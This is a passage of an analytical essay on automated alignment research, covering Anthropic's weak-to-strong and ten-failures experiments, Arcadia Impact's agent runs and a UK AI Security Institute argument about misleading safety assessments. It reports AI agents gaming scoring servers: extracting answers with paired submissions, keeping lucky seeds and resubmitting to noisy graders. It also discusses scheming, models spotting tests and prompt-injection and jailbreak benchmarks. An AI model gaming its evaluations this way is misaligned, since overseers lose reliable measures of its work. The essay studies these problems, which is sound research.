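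Agents could also use the scoring server to find correct answers, which its builders had not intended. An agent could submit the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the higher score showed which answer was correct. Agents did this for the five test examples they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained one method many times with different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices made in training), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation.

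The authors had foreseen none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of research, which is too few to be practical. At any higher limit, the agents rationed their submissions and did the same things.

Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up, so the 0.97 isn't simply a product of cheating, but it may still be too high. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. When many methods are compared on the same data, the best score is usually partly luck. Human researchers can also be tempted to use test data this way. Burns and colleagues found that when they used the true answers to choose when to stop training, the PGR on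 language tasks was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. They didn't consider this a valid method, and they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of development.

### New data and a production model

The better evidence for the agents' work comes from data they had not used to develop their methods. Wen and colleagues took two ideas from the chat data and applied them to maths and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not the methods. The agents' best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

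The best idea therefore looks like a real advance, at least for this pair of models. The failure is also informative, because someone who read the method and knew how weak the student was at judging code could have predicted it.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of human preferences between chat replies. Their best attempt gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the idea as the EM posterior method, which had reached 0.78 on the chat data, so the trial is little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless describes the 0.5-point result as the winning method failing in production, and Anthropic's summary also calls the idea the agents' most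 effective.

The EM posterior method uses the strong model's leanings to correct the weak labels, so it needs a model that clearly leans towards one reply. On the production data, the leanings were too slight to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking was too crude. They made the model answer A or B immediately and did not try letting it reason first, which might have produced a clearer signal.

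The trial tested only one idea, with one way of asking, so it can't establish that the agents' methods fail in production, but the experiment also has no evidence that they work there. Results on small models are a limited guide, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the reverse. Approaches based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) mostly failed on the small Qwen models but might work on more capable ones. An agent that drops an idea after a poor score on a small model could miss one that would have helped on a large model.

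### Who designs the test

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations, which means finding measures that agents can keep improving on without overfitting to the quirks of particular data. Their experiment supports the first part of this claim well, since proposing and executing ideas was inexpensive once a good measure existed. It can't establish what limits the rest of alignment research, because they deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

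It is also doubtful that the bottleneck has moved. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from designing benchmarks and metrics, and describes the design work as "often the hardest part" of empirical alignment research and as having more in common with conceptual work. If that is right, evaluation was a bottleneck all along, and it has become more obvious because experiments are now easier to run.

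Similar runs outside Anthropic support this. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by a team at the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact, describes three runs in which four to six Claude agents shared their findings and competed on a hidden measure. In one run, the agents had to teach a model some made-up concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But when the team questioned copies of the agents partway through, they learned that one agent had concluded the score was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten near-identical entries so that one might score well by chance.

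Another run asked agents to gather evidence for a blog post, which a language model graded. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had noticed that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text until it got a better one. Arcadia Impact ran this task with both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than the model in Anthropic's experiment, and saw much the same behaviour. So stronger models did not make up for a poor measure, though the team thinks that telling the agents which conclusion to argue for may have encouraged them to game it. The remaining run is a partial counterexample, because the agents reached the maximum score immediately and then devised harder measures themselves.

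Telling agents what the measure is for may not be enough either. A commenter on the post asked Claude Fable to write an image-processing program, allowed it 20 submissions, and explained that the true goal was to do well on a hidden test set. Its last 13 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds.

Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually take over some of the evaluation. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, people could use it to train agents to judge fuzzy tasks, such as how well someone has scoped a research project. But calculating a PGR requires true labels, which fuzzy tasks don't have. People would have to test the method on tasks that have true labels and trust that it carries over to tasks that don't. In this experiment, one of two ideas failed to carry over from chat replies to code.

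For now, an organisation that wants to use agents this way needs people who can build a dataset and test it for loopholes, and who know the field well enough to be suspicious of a score that looks too good. These people will probably cost more than the agents. If a researcher costs $150 an hour in salary and overheads, the $18,000 that Anthropic spent on agents would pay for 120 hours, or three weeks of one person's work. The five authors probably spent longer than that preparing three datasets, closing the loopholes and checking the winning methods.

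The work also has to continue, because test data becomes less useful each time it is used. Agents learn a little more about the test set from each score, and after enough submissions a high score means very little. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents do their research on several datasets from different fields, then testing their ideas on entirely new ones. Each new problem also needs its own data, and in Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time. An organisation needs a reserve of data that no agent has touched, and someone with the authority to stop teams from trying their methods on it early. Agents can use up a dataset in days, so people have to start building new ones well before they are needed.

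Access to production systems is harder to arrange than staff or data. Anyone can repeat the experiment on the Qwen models, since Anthropic has published the code and datasets. The trial on Sonnet 4 required the company's own training system, staff who could adapt the method to it, and time on chips that products and capability research also need. A more thorough trial, testing several of the agents' ideas with more than one way of reading the model's preferences, would have required more of all three. A method for production also has to run efficiently on the company's hardware and work with its existing systems. Wen and colleagues count these among the fuzzier requirements that a single score does not capture. A team outside the company, or one inside it without a firm claim on those chips, would have had to stop at the small models and might never have learned that the method had no measurable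 effect on a large one.

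## Anthropic's ten-failures experiment: benchmarks, records and independent scoring

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents tried to raise a single score and found ways to do so without solving the problem. The follow-up made this harder. Agents had to improve on several tests at once and describe each method in writing before they could find out whether it worked. Anthropic also hid a further test from them.

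In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had reduced ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models that anyone can download. A later version has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Well-characterised failures are ones that people have already defined and learned to measure, and the experiment relied heavily on that earlier work.

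### Ten failures and a team of agents

Chen and his co-authors chose widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show. The agents worked on one failure at a time, in a target model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The hidden test checked for the same kind of failure in a new setting.

| Failure | What the model does | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | Users who assume something false and push back over several turns |
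| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action to gain an advantage | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | States something it believes to be false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
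| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Cases under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Games that set rewards against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

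Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods. Five others, the automated alignment researchers, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the guide and the team's results so far, picked a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. A team tried roughly 150 methods.

The rules barred agents from copying good behaviour into the target model from themselves or any stronger model, so that any gain would come from the method itself. Most methods relied on the target model's own answers, often after filtering out the bad ones.

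### A score that depends on the weakest result

For each failure, the agents had three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or situations with a fixed way of scoring. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguised harmful requests with a string of text that confuses the model, a role-play, or a change of wording. A model that had only learned to spot role-plays would still fail on the other two. The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve and how the target model scored at the start, but they never saw the test questions.

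Chen and colleagues measured progress on each benchmark by the closed fraction, which is the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method covers. If a perfect score is 1, the closed fraction on benchmark *b* is

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before training}}{1 - \text{score before training}}$$

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.9 has gained 0.4 of a possible 0.5, so its closed fraction is 0.8. A model that gets worse has a negative closed fraction.

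To get a single score from *n* benchmarks, they took the geometric mean, which multiplies the closed fractions together and takes the *n*th root:

$$G = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a method's closed fractions on three benchmarks are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The arithmetic mean is 0.57, which looks respectable, but the geometric mean is 0.40.

| Closed fractions | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
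|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

With the geometric mean, an agent gains about six times as much from improving its worst benchmark result as from improving its best, whereas the gains would be equal with the arithmetic mean. Its overall score is zero if any benchmark stays where it started. In the sycophancy run, the best method closed 68 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 33 percent on another, but its overall score was only 26 percent because the remaining benchmark improved much less.

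### Checks on the agents' work

In April, some agents extracted correct answers from the server that scored their predictions. In the new experiment, agents submitted the trained model instead of predictions. A separate evaluator ran it on the test questions and returned only overall figures. The hidden benchmark was stored under a user account that the agents had no permission to read, so its secrecy did not depend on their good behaviour.

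The evaluator also tested general knowledge, school maths and the ability to follow precise instructions, since a method can make a model safer by making it less useful. It disqualified a method if the trained model did significantly worse than the original on any of the three. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points for the evaluator to reject the method. The instruction-following score fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

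The methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, although Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary for general readers, says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Any one of the ten drops could be noise, but ten out of ten are hard to put down to luck, because ten coin tosses all come up heads only about once in a thousand tries. The ten results aren't fully independent, though, as some of them share a target model.

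Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper on its method. The paper covered the reasons for expecting the method to work, at least five earlier works, the exact training objective and the data, but no results. The system froze the text and later posted it with the score. When agents try 150 methods, some will do well by luck, and it is easy to invent a good explanation afterwards. The frozen text records what the agent expected beforehand. People can also use it to understand a method without rerunning it, but not to determine whether a high score was due to luck.

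A copy of Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data, or that took training data from a larger model or from the agent itself. Another automated reviewer compared the code with the write-up, and rejected the method if the two differed or if the write-up left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Approval applied only to that exact code, so any edit required a new review. Chen and his co-authors excluded the 2.4 percent of the experiment's 1,601 runs that broke the rules.

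The code reviewer was the same model as the researchers, so it may have shared their blind spots. This makes the hidden benchmark more important, because a bad method that gets past the reviewer is still tested on questions it wasn't built for.

### Gains on hidden tests and larger models

According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap on their benchmarks, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the team's leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Ten successes out of ten is a clear improvement on the weak-to-strong experiment, where only one of two ideas carried over to coding, but this test was easier because the new data concerned the same failure.

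Chen and his co-authors then tested the methods with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. An auditor model invents a situation that might bring out the failure and talks to the target model for up to five turns. A judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Petri is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark because they had used the benchmark to choose among the leading methods, but had not used Petri to choose anything. The methods scored better than the untrained model on almost every failure and length of conversation.

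The improvement varied a lot. The prompt-injection method lowered the Petri rating from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86 percent of the way to a perfect 1. The deception method lowered it from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28 percent of the way, although the best deception method had closed 82 percent of the gap on its benchmarks. A reader who saw only the benchmark results would think the agents had nearly solved deception in this model.

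The last stretch of optimisation may also have added very little. Chen and his co-authors audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for these two failures. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well as the winner. On prompt injection, the middle method achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement. Their possible explanations include that the benchmarks could not guide any further improvement, or that small models can't become much safer in 30 minutes of training. With only four methods per failure, they could not tell which was right. If the benchmarks were the limit, a developer would do better to pay for new ones than for another hundred attempts on the old ones.

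### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented them, trained the target models and scored the results in the same way as the agents' methods.

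The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers closed 20 percent on average. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the agents' figure includes only winning methods while the human figure includes all six researchers. Anthropic also says that Claude's best deception method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed more than 60 percent of the gap.

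That idea was also very similar to the agents' winning idea. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly, using its own honest answers as examples. The human researcher proposed concentrating on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agent paired true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

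The most serious problem with the comparison is that the human researchers never saw a score. The researcher who proposed the best deception idea described its settings as "starting values to tune", but could not tune them. An agent could see that its method had failed on one benchmark, fix the problem and try again, about 150 times per team. The geometric mean made this advantage larger, because an idea that greatly improves two benchmarks but misses the third scores zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability tests. Where every human idea had scored zero, the agents only had to score above zero. Where the best human idea had failed the capability tests, Chen and his co-authors still counted its safety score, and the agents had to beat that. On the other four failures, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human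 idea.

The agents' result is also too high because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Suppose 150 methods all have a true score of 0.50, and chance typically moves a measured score up or down by 0.03. The highest measured score will then average about 0.58. Human ideas had less chance to benefit from luck, because there were only a few for each failure and each score combined three training runs. Chen and his co-authors acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

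An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, but the $4 covers only the use of the Claude model, not the chips for training. If a chip costs $3 an hour (an invented figure) and each agent uses one throughout, five agents working for 48 hours cost $1,680, compared with $1,200 for a researcher's eight hours. For similar amounts of money, the agents produce about 150 methods with scores, while the researcher produces one idea that still needs testing. This gives the agents an advantage even if their ideas are no better.

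### Starting from a human idea

Chen and colleagues also gave each of the 30 human ideas to a new run as a starting point. They told the agents to implement the idea faithfully first, then let them change or abandon it. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

In April, giving agents separate directions had helped. Chen and his co-authors tried something similar on jailbreaks by giving each of the five agents a different human idea. These teams' methods were more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and the final scores were no better. Perhaps the agents needed directions less this time because the failures had well-known remedies. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods used versions of one published technique.

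Every run began with the same guide to the literature, so even the agents that chose their own direction were choosing mostly among human ideas. The result therefore does not show that agents can do without human ideas. Chen and his co-authors note that the comparison tests who should set the direction and does not measure how much human ideas help. For a research manager, the result suggests that an expert's time is better spent on something other than suggesting a first method, at least for a failure that already has a large literature.

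### An early test on Claude Opus 4.8

Developers hope that each generation of models will help align the next, but in the main experiment a strong model improved much weaker ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a small version of the harder case, in which a weaker model tries to improve a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a copy saved partway through training). The checkpoint had gone through some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally does. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general ability.

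The agent had to reduce all ten failures together and could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. The solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

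That ratio overstates the agent's achievement, because production training has to deal with many kinds of behaviour beyond these ten and leave the model good at everything customers use it for. The agent also chose its solution using the same type of audit that produced the 65 percent, so this test lacks the protection that a separate hidden benchmark gave the main experiment. No one knows whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The result is still encouraging, because Sonnet 5 greatly improved a slightly more capable model with very little data. But it provides little evidence about cases where the model being trained is much more capable than the agent, or where the agent would prefer its successor to stay misaligned.

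### What earlier research supplied

The benchmarks for the ten failures draw on 29 earlier publications. Most date from 2023 to 2025, but one source for the social-bias benchmarks is a 2004 economics study in which researchers sent employers job applications with either white-sounding or Black-sounding names.

These publications supplied definitions as well as questions. Measuring deception, for instance, requires distinguishing lying from being wrong. MASK, the benchmark that the deception agents optimised against, does this by asking a model what it believes in a neutral setting and then checking whether it contradicts itself under pressure. Africa calls this work formalisation, and it had already been done when the agents started.

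Chen and his co-authors read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark. They checked that the answer key was right, that the benchmark differed from the others for the same failure, and that it brought out the failure and not just confusion about the task. If there were 50 benchmarks and each example or response took two minutes, the reading would take about 83 hours, or two weeks of one person's work. A small team could manage that, but only because other people had already built the benchmarks.

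Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to showing what agents can do without this supply. A team working on prompt injection optimised against a single benchmark instead of several, and closed 70.9 percent of the gap on it. The team's method was then tested on two prompt-injection benchmarks it had never seen. It closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9 percent). They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, giving each team a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but on average none of the winning methods made a meaningful difference on the others.

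The agents in these runs were as capable as those in the main experiment and had the same kind of access to earlier literature. Agents given several benchmarks found methods that carried over to new tests, while agents given only one mostly did not. This is the paper's best evidence that good measures contribute something a capable model can't easily supply for itself. A future model might know from experience that one benchmark is too narrow and build others before it starts, but these agents had no reason to, because their score didn't reward it.

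Measuring what a method might damage was just as necessary. In two week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, agents worked on ten kinds of harmful behaviour together, and Chen and his co-authors rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests. On the smaller model, the best accepted solution scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0 and would have ranked first without this check, but it made the model too ready to refuse. The researchers had added the check in advance because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe.

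The literature's contribution is harder to measure. When the agents had no internet access, the guide to earlier work raised their score on sycophancy from 20.7 to 29.4 percent. Removing the shared forum lowered it from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs vary by more than these differences, which may therefore be partly or wholly due to chance. Claude had also presumably learned much of the literature in training, so removing the guide doesn't remove that knowledge, and nobody can run the experiment with an equally able agent that has never read a paper on alignment.

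In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues argued that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They contrasted it with the research that worries Bowkis and colleagues, where people have to judge the results and may miss errors. In the later version, they refer more carefully to benchmarks and evaluations that people specify in advance. People still exercise judgement, but earlier, when they decide what counts as deception and which questions will reveal it. A benchmark is only a proxy for good behaviour in the world, so a mistake in designing it affects every method that agents develop with it.

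### Failures without a benchmark

Some failures are so rare or so new that nobody has a benchmark for them, so agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues add that a flaw may look too minor to study in today's models but become dangerous in more capable ones.

Some of the missing measures may take fairly little work to build. A Petri audit needs a short description of the behaviour and a scale for judging it, but no list of questions with known answers. In the week-long runs, one audit rated all ten behaviours from the same set of conversations, whereas benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 separate evaluations. Someone still has to know which behaviour to describe, and the judging model has to detect it when it appears.

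Models might help with this too. Chen and his co-authors suggest training a model on the failures of past generations to predict those of the next, and building a system that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. They have not yet tried either. One run in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* gives some reason for optimism. Agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that further training would not remove it. They found a method that worked and devised harder tests themselves, as did agents in a repeat of the run. But the researchers had already defined the problem and given the agents a first test. Agents that can improve a test may still be unable to notice a failure that no one has described.

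Slow failures, such as a model misbehaving only after several days of work on a project, are difficult even when people know what to look for. In the main experiment, five agents could try about 150 methods in two days. If each test took two days, they would need 60 days for the same number. Faster or cleverer agents would shorten this only if they needed fewer attempts or found a quick test that predicts the slow one's result. Chen and his co-authors warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason.

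Existing benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Chen and his co-authors excluded any benchmark on which the target model already scored above 0.9, because it left too little room for improvement. More capable models will pass that threshold on more benchmarks. Anthropic has released its research system as open source, so other organisations can run the same loop on their own models. They will also need people to watch deployed models for new kinds of bad behaviour, define those behaviours and write tests for them. At least some of those people should be independent of the agents that develop the fixes. If the same agents write both the test and the fix, both can contain the same misunderstanding of the failure, and the fix will score highly anyway.

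## The UK AI Security Institute's case that checked research can still mislead

In both of Anthropic's experiments, agents worked towards a score, and people could test afterwards whether a method held up on new data. A developer deciding whether to deploy a new model has no such score and must judge what a large body of research implies about the model. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that this judgement could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone and people have reviewed the research.

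### From honest agents to a wrong assessment

Automated alignment research could fail because scheming agents sabotage it. It could also fail because agents and people together find no way to align the next model, though the developer would then at least know that it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They worry about a developer that has failed and thinks it has succeeded. Their argument has four premises:

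1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment. To justify deployment, the estimated chance that the next model is scheming must be low. The estimate must also be calibrated, so that of all the models rated at 1 percent, about one in a hundred really is scheming.
2. Nobody can measure alignment directly. The estimate therefore depends on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and on judgements about what the substitutes imply.
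3. People get some of these judgements systematically wrong, and so will agents that learn from human feedback.
4. Most fields correct such errors by trying again, but a developer that deploys a dangerous model may not get another try.

The UK AI Security Institute concludes that even if no agent in a research programme is deceptive, the programme could produce a persuasive assessment that leads a developer to deploy a dangerous model.

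The assessment can take many forms, including a risk report, a collection of experiments or one person's judgement. The strictest form is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). If the new model will do alignment research, the assessment also has to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next model, so a mistake in one assessment can damage the next.

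The third premise of Bowkis and colleagues is that alignment research contains tasks on which people are wrong in a consistent direction, so adding more reviewers doesn't help. This is a stronger claim than that the tasks are fuzzy. Recognising a bus in a photograph is a fuzzy task because nobody can write down exact rules for it, but people can easily tell whether an answer is right. The paper's example of a consistent error is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through, despite a lack of evidence. Physicists abandoned it only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. The delay was tolerable in physics, but hypotheses in psychology are harder to verify, and that field has corrected its errors less well.

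Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. Alignment researchers may therefore have to do without direct feedback, the most useful kind. Capability teams seldom face this trade-off, because they lose time and money when a training run fails but can start again.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because developers do learn from one model to the next. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, conceded in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that developers don't have "exactly one shot". He worries that models much smarter than people may behave differently from any model developers have practised on. The argument also shows only that the failure could happen. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how often it would, so someone could accept all four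 premises and still prefer the plan to the alternatives.

### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Human research contains errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find it harder to catch the errors of AI agents.

Companies train agents partly on human approval. Errors that reviewers notice lower the reward, so training tends to remove those errors and leave the ones reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of the 100 errors in a body of research, and training then removes nine tenths of the kinds they catch. Of the 28 errors left, 20 still go undetected. The research has improved, but reviewers now find 8 errors instead of 80 and may conclude that it is almost clean. Further training could also teach agents to make errors more convincing. Irving compares this to a Go program that trains against one weak opponent, learns tricks that beat that opponent,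 and then loses badly to a strong player.

Agents also make mistakes that people would not. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers are unlikely to look for this mistake because human researchers rarely make it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they may detect a test through details that no reviewer would think to check.

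Agents also produce more research than people do, so reviewers have to hurry. An assessment that cites hundreds of results has more ways to go wrong than one that cites ten. Some future alignment arguments may also be impossible for people to follow, perhaps because they use concepts no human has. This is the most speculative of the five reasons. A developer could refuse to count such arguments as evidence, but it might then have no alignment method that works.

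The remaining reason is that agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are likely to coincide. There is good evidence for something similar in AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models about 1,000 questions with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar{\varphi}$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

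$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes.

More capable models may still share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases. Both studies used models that are now old. More accurate models also make fewer errors in total, which could outweigh the overlap.

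Human research has most of these faults too. Scientists write to please reviewers, follow the same intellectual fashions and publish more than anyone can read. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and claim only that AI makes the faults worse. Kohli's calculation would support their claim better if it included a human panel for comparison, because a group of human experts might also count as fewer votes than it has members.

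### When every paper is correct

An assessment can be wrong because one of its papers is wrong. For example, an agent might conclude that a model is honest from a test that the model recognised as a test. A careful reader of that paper could in principle find the mistake. But an assessment can also be wrong when every paper in it is correct and describes its own uncertainty properly, if the papers share an assumption and whoever combines them treats them as independent evidence. Rereading the papers one at a time will not reveal this mistake, because it was made in combining them.

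Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten depend on the same theory of how models work, such as the idea that a chatbot's behaviour comes from a character the model has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers lose their value as evidence.

Invented numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. A safe model passes every test, and a dangerous model passes each test half the time. Write *L* for the chance that a dangerous model passes all the tests. After the model has passed them all, Bayes' rule gives

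$$P(\text{dangerous}) = \frac{0.2L}{0.2L + 0.8}$$

If ten tests are independent, *L* is one half to the tenth power, or 1/1,024. The probability that the model is dangerous falls from 20 percent to 0.024 percent, about 1 in 4,100.

Now suppose that all ten tests share an assumption, for example that the model can't detect when it is being tested, and that this assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false. If it is false, every model passes. *L* is then 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.101, and the probability that the model is dangerous is 2.5 percent, about 1 in 41. The model passes all ten tests in both cases, but the risk is a hundred times higher when the tests share the assumption.

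| Tests that the model passes | *L* | Probability that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10 independent tests | 0.00098 | 0.024% |
| 10 tests that share one assumption | 0.101 | 2.5% |
| 100 tests that share one assumption | 0.100 | 2.4% |
| 10 tests, in two groups of five with separate assumptions | 0.016 | 0.41% |
| 10 tests, in five groups of two with separate assumptions | 0.0036 | 0.09% |

Ninety more tests of the same kind hardly reduce the risk, though agents can produce them most easily. Dividing the original ten tests between two unrelated assumptions, each with a 10 percent chance of being false, reduces the risk by a factor of six. A developer with a limited review budget should therefore shift some of it from collecting more of the same kind of evidence to finding different kinds.

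The shared assumption would also be hard to spot by comparing tests in pairs. For a dangerous model, the correlation between any two of the ten results is only about 0.09, on a scale where 1 means they always match. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that relied on this being impossible would fail at once.

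The hundredfold difference depends on the invented 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is false. If that chance were 1 percent, the risk after ten passes would be 0.27 percent, still 11 times the independent figure. In a real assessment, someone has to estimate this chance for each assumption, and it is hard to see what data they could use.

Bowkis and colleagues mention some partial solutions. Safety engineers already use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but these include only the links that somebody has thought of. An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the evidence simpler to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring those studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions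 from them. This would give people less to read, but it would not remove a shared mistake, because an agent would predict the original conclusions very well from studies that repeated it.

### Starting with research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful, because he thinks people can evaluate a good deal of alignment research. Some of it aims to improve a number, and much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which researchers test ideas with experiments or check them with formal methods such as mathematical proof. People have a strong record of evaluating such science, but a much weaker one with what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting, where they can only think and argue about a claim.

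Carlsmith would therefore automate the checkable research first. Experiments on AI models are quick to run, and researchers can look inside a model much more easily than a neuroscientist can look inside a brain. Once agents can do this work at the level of top human experts, developers could have them do a huge amount of it to improve methods for evaluating conceptual research.

Carlsmith also takes some comfort from other fields. Companies want agents that can do biology and design products, which are hard to evaluate too, so they have a commercial reason to solve the evaluation problem. Until they do, it will slow capability research as well. But he recognises that companies may automate AI research long before biology, in which case the solutions could arrive too late, and that mistakes elsewhere usually do less harm than a false safety case.

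Automating research in this order is sensible, but the problem of combining evidence remains. Carlsmith counts writing a safety case as partly conceptual, because someone has to turn many experimental results into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can make, mostly by themselves, whatever conceptual advances the first expert-level research agents require. Bowkis and colleagues also expect people to make most of the important judgements in the early stages. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how far to trust the people who combine the results, and less about what agents should do first.

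Carlsmith also helps explain why reviewers might do worse with AI research than with human research of the same quality. A reviewer judges both the work and the process that produced it. A manager who checks an employee's code may catch honest bugs but not hidden ones, and that is enough if the manager has good reason to believe the employee isn't hiding any. Reviewers have much less of this background knowledge about AI agents, so they have to rely more on the work itself.

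### Leike's case for optimism

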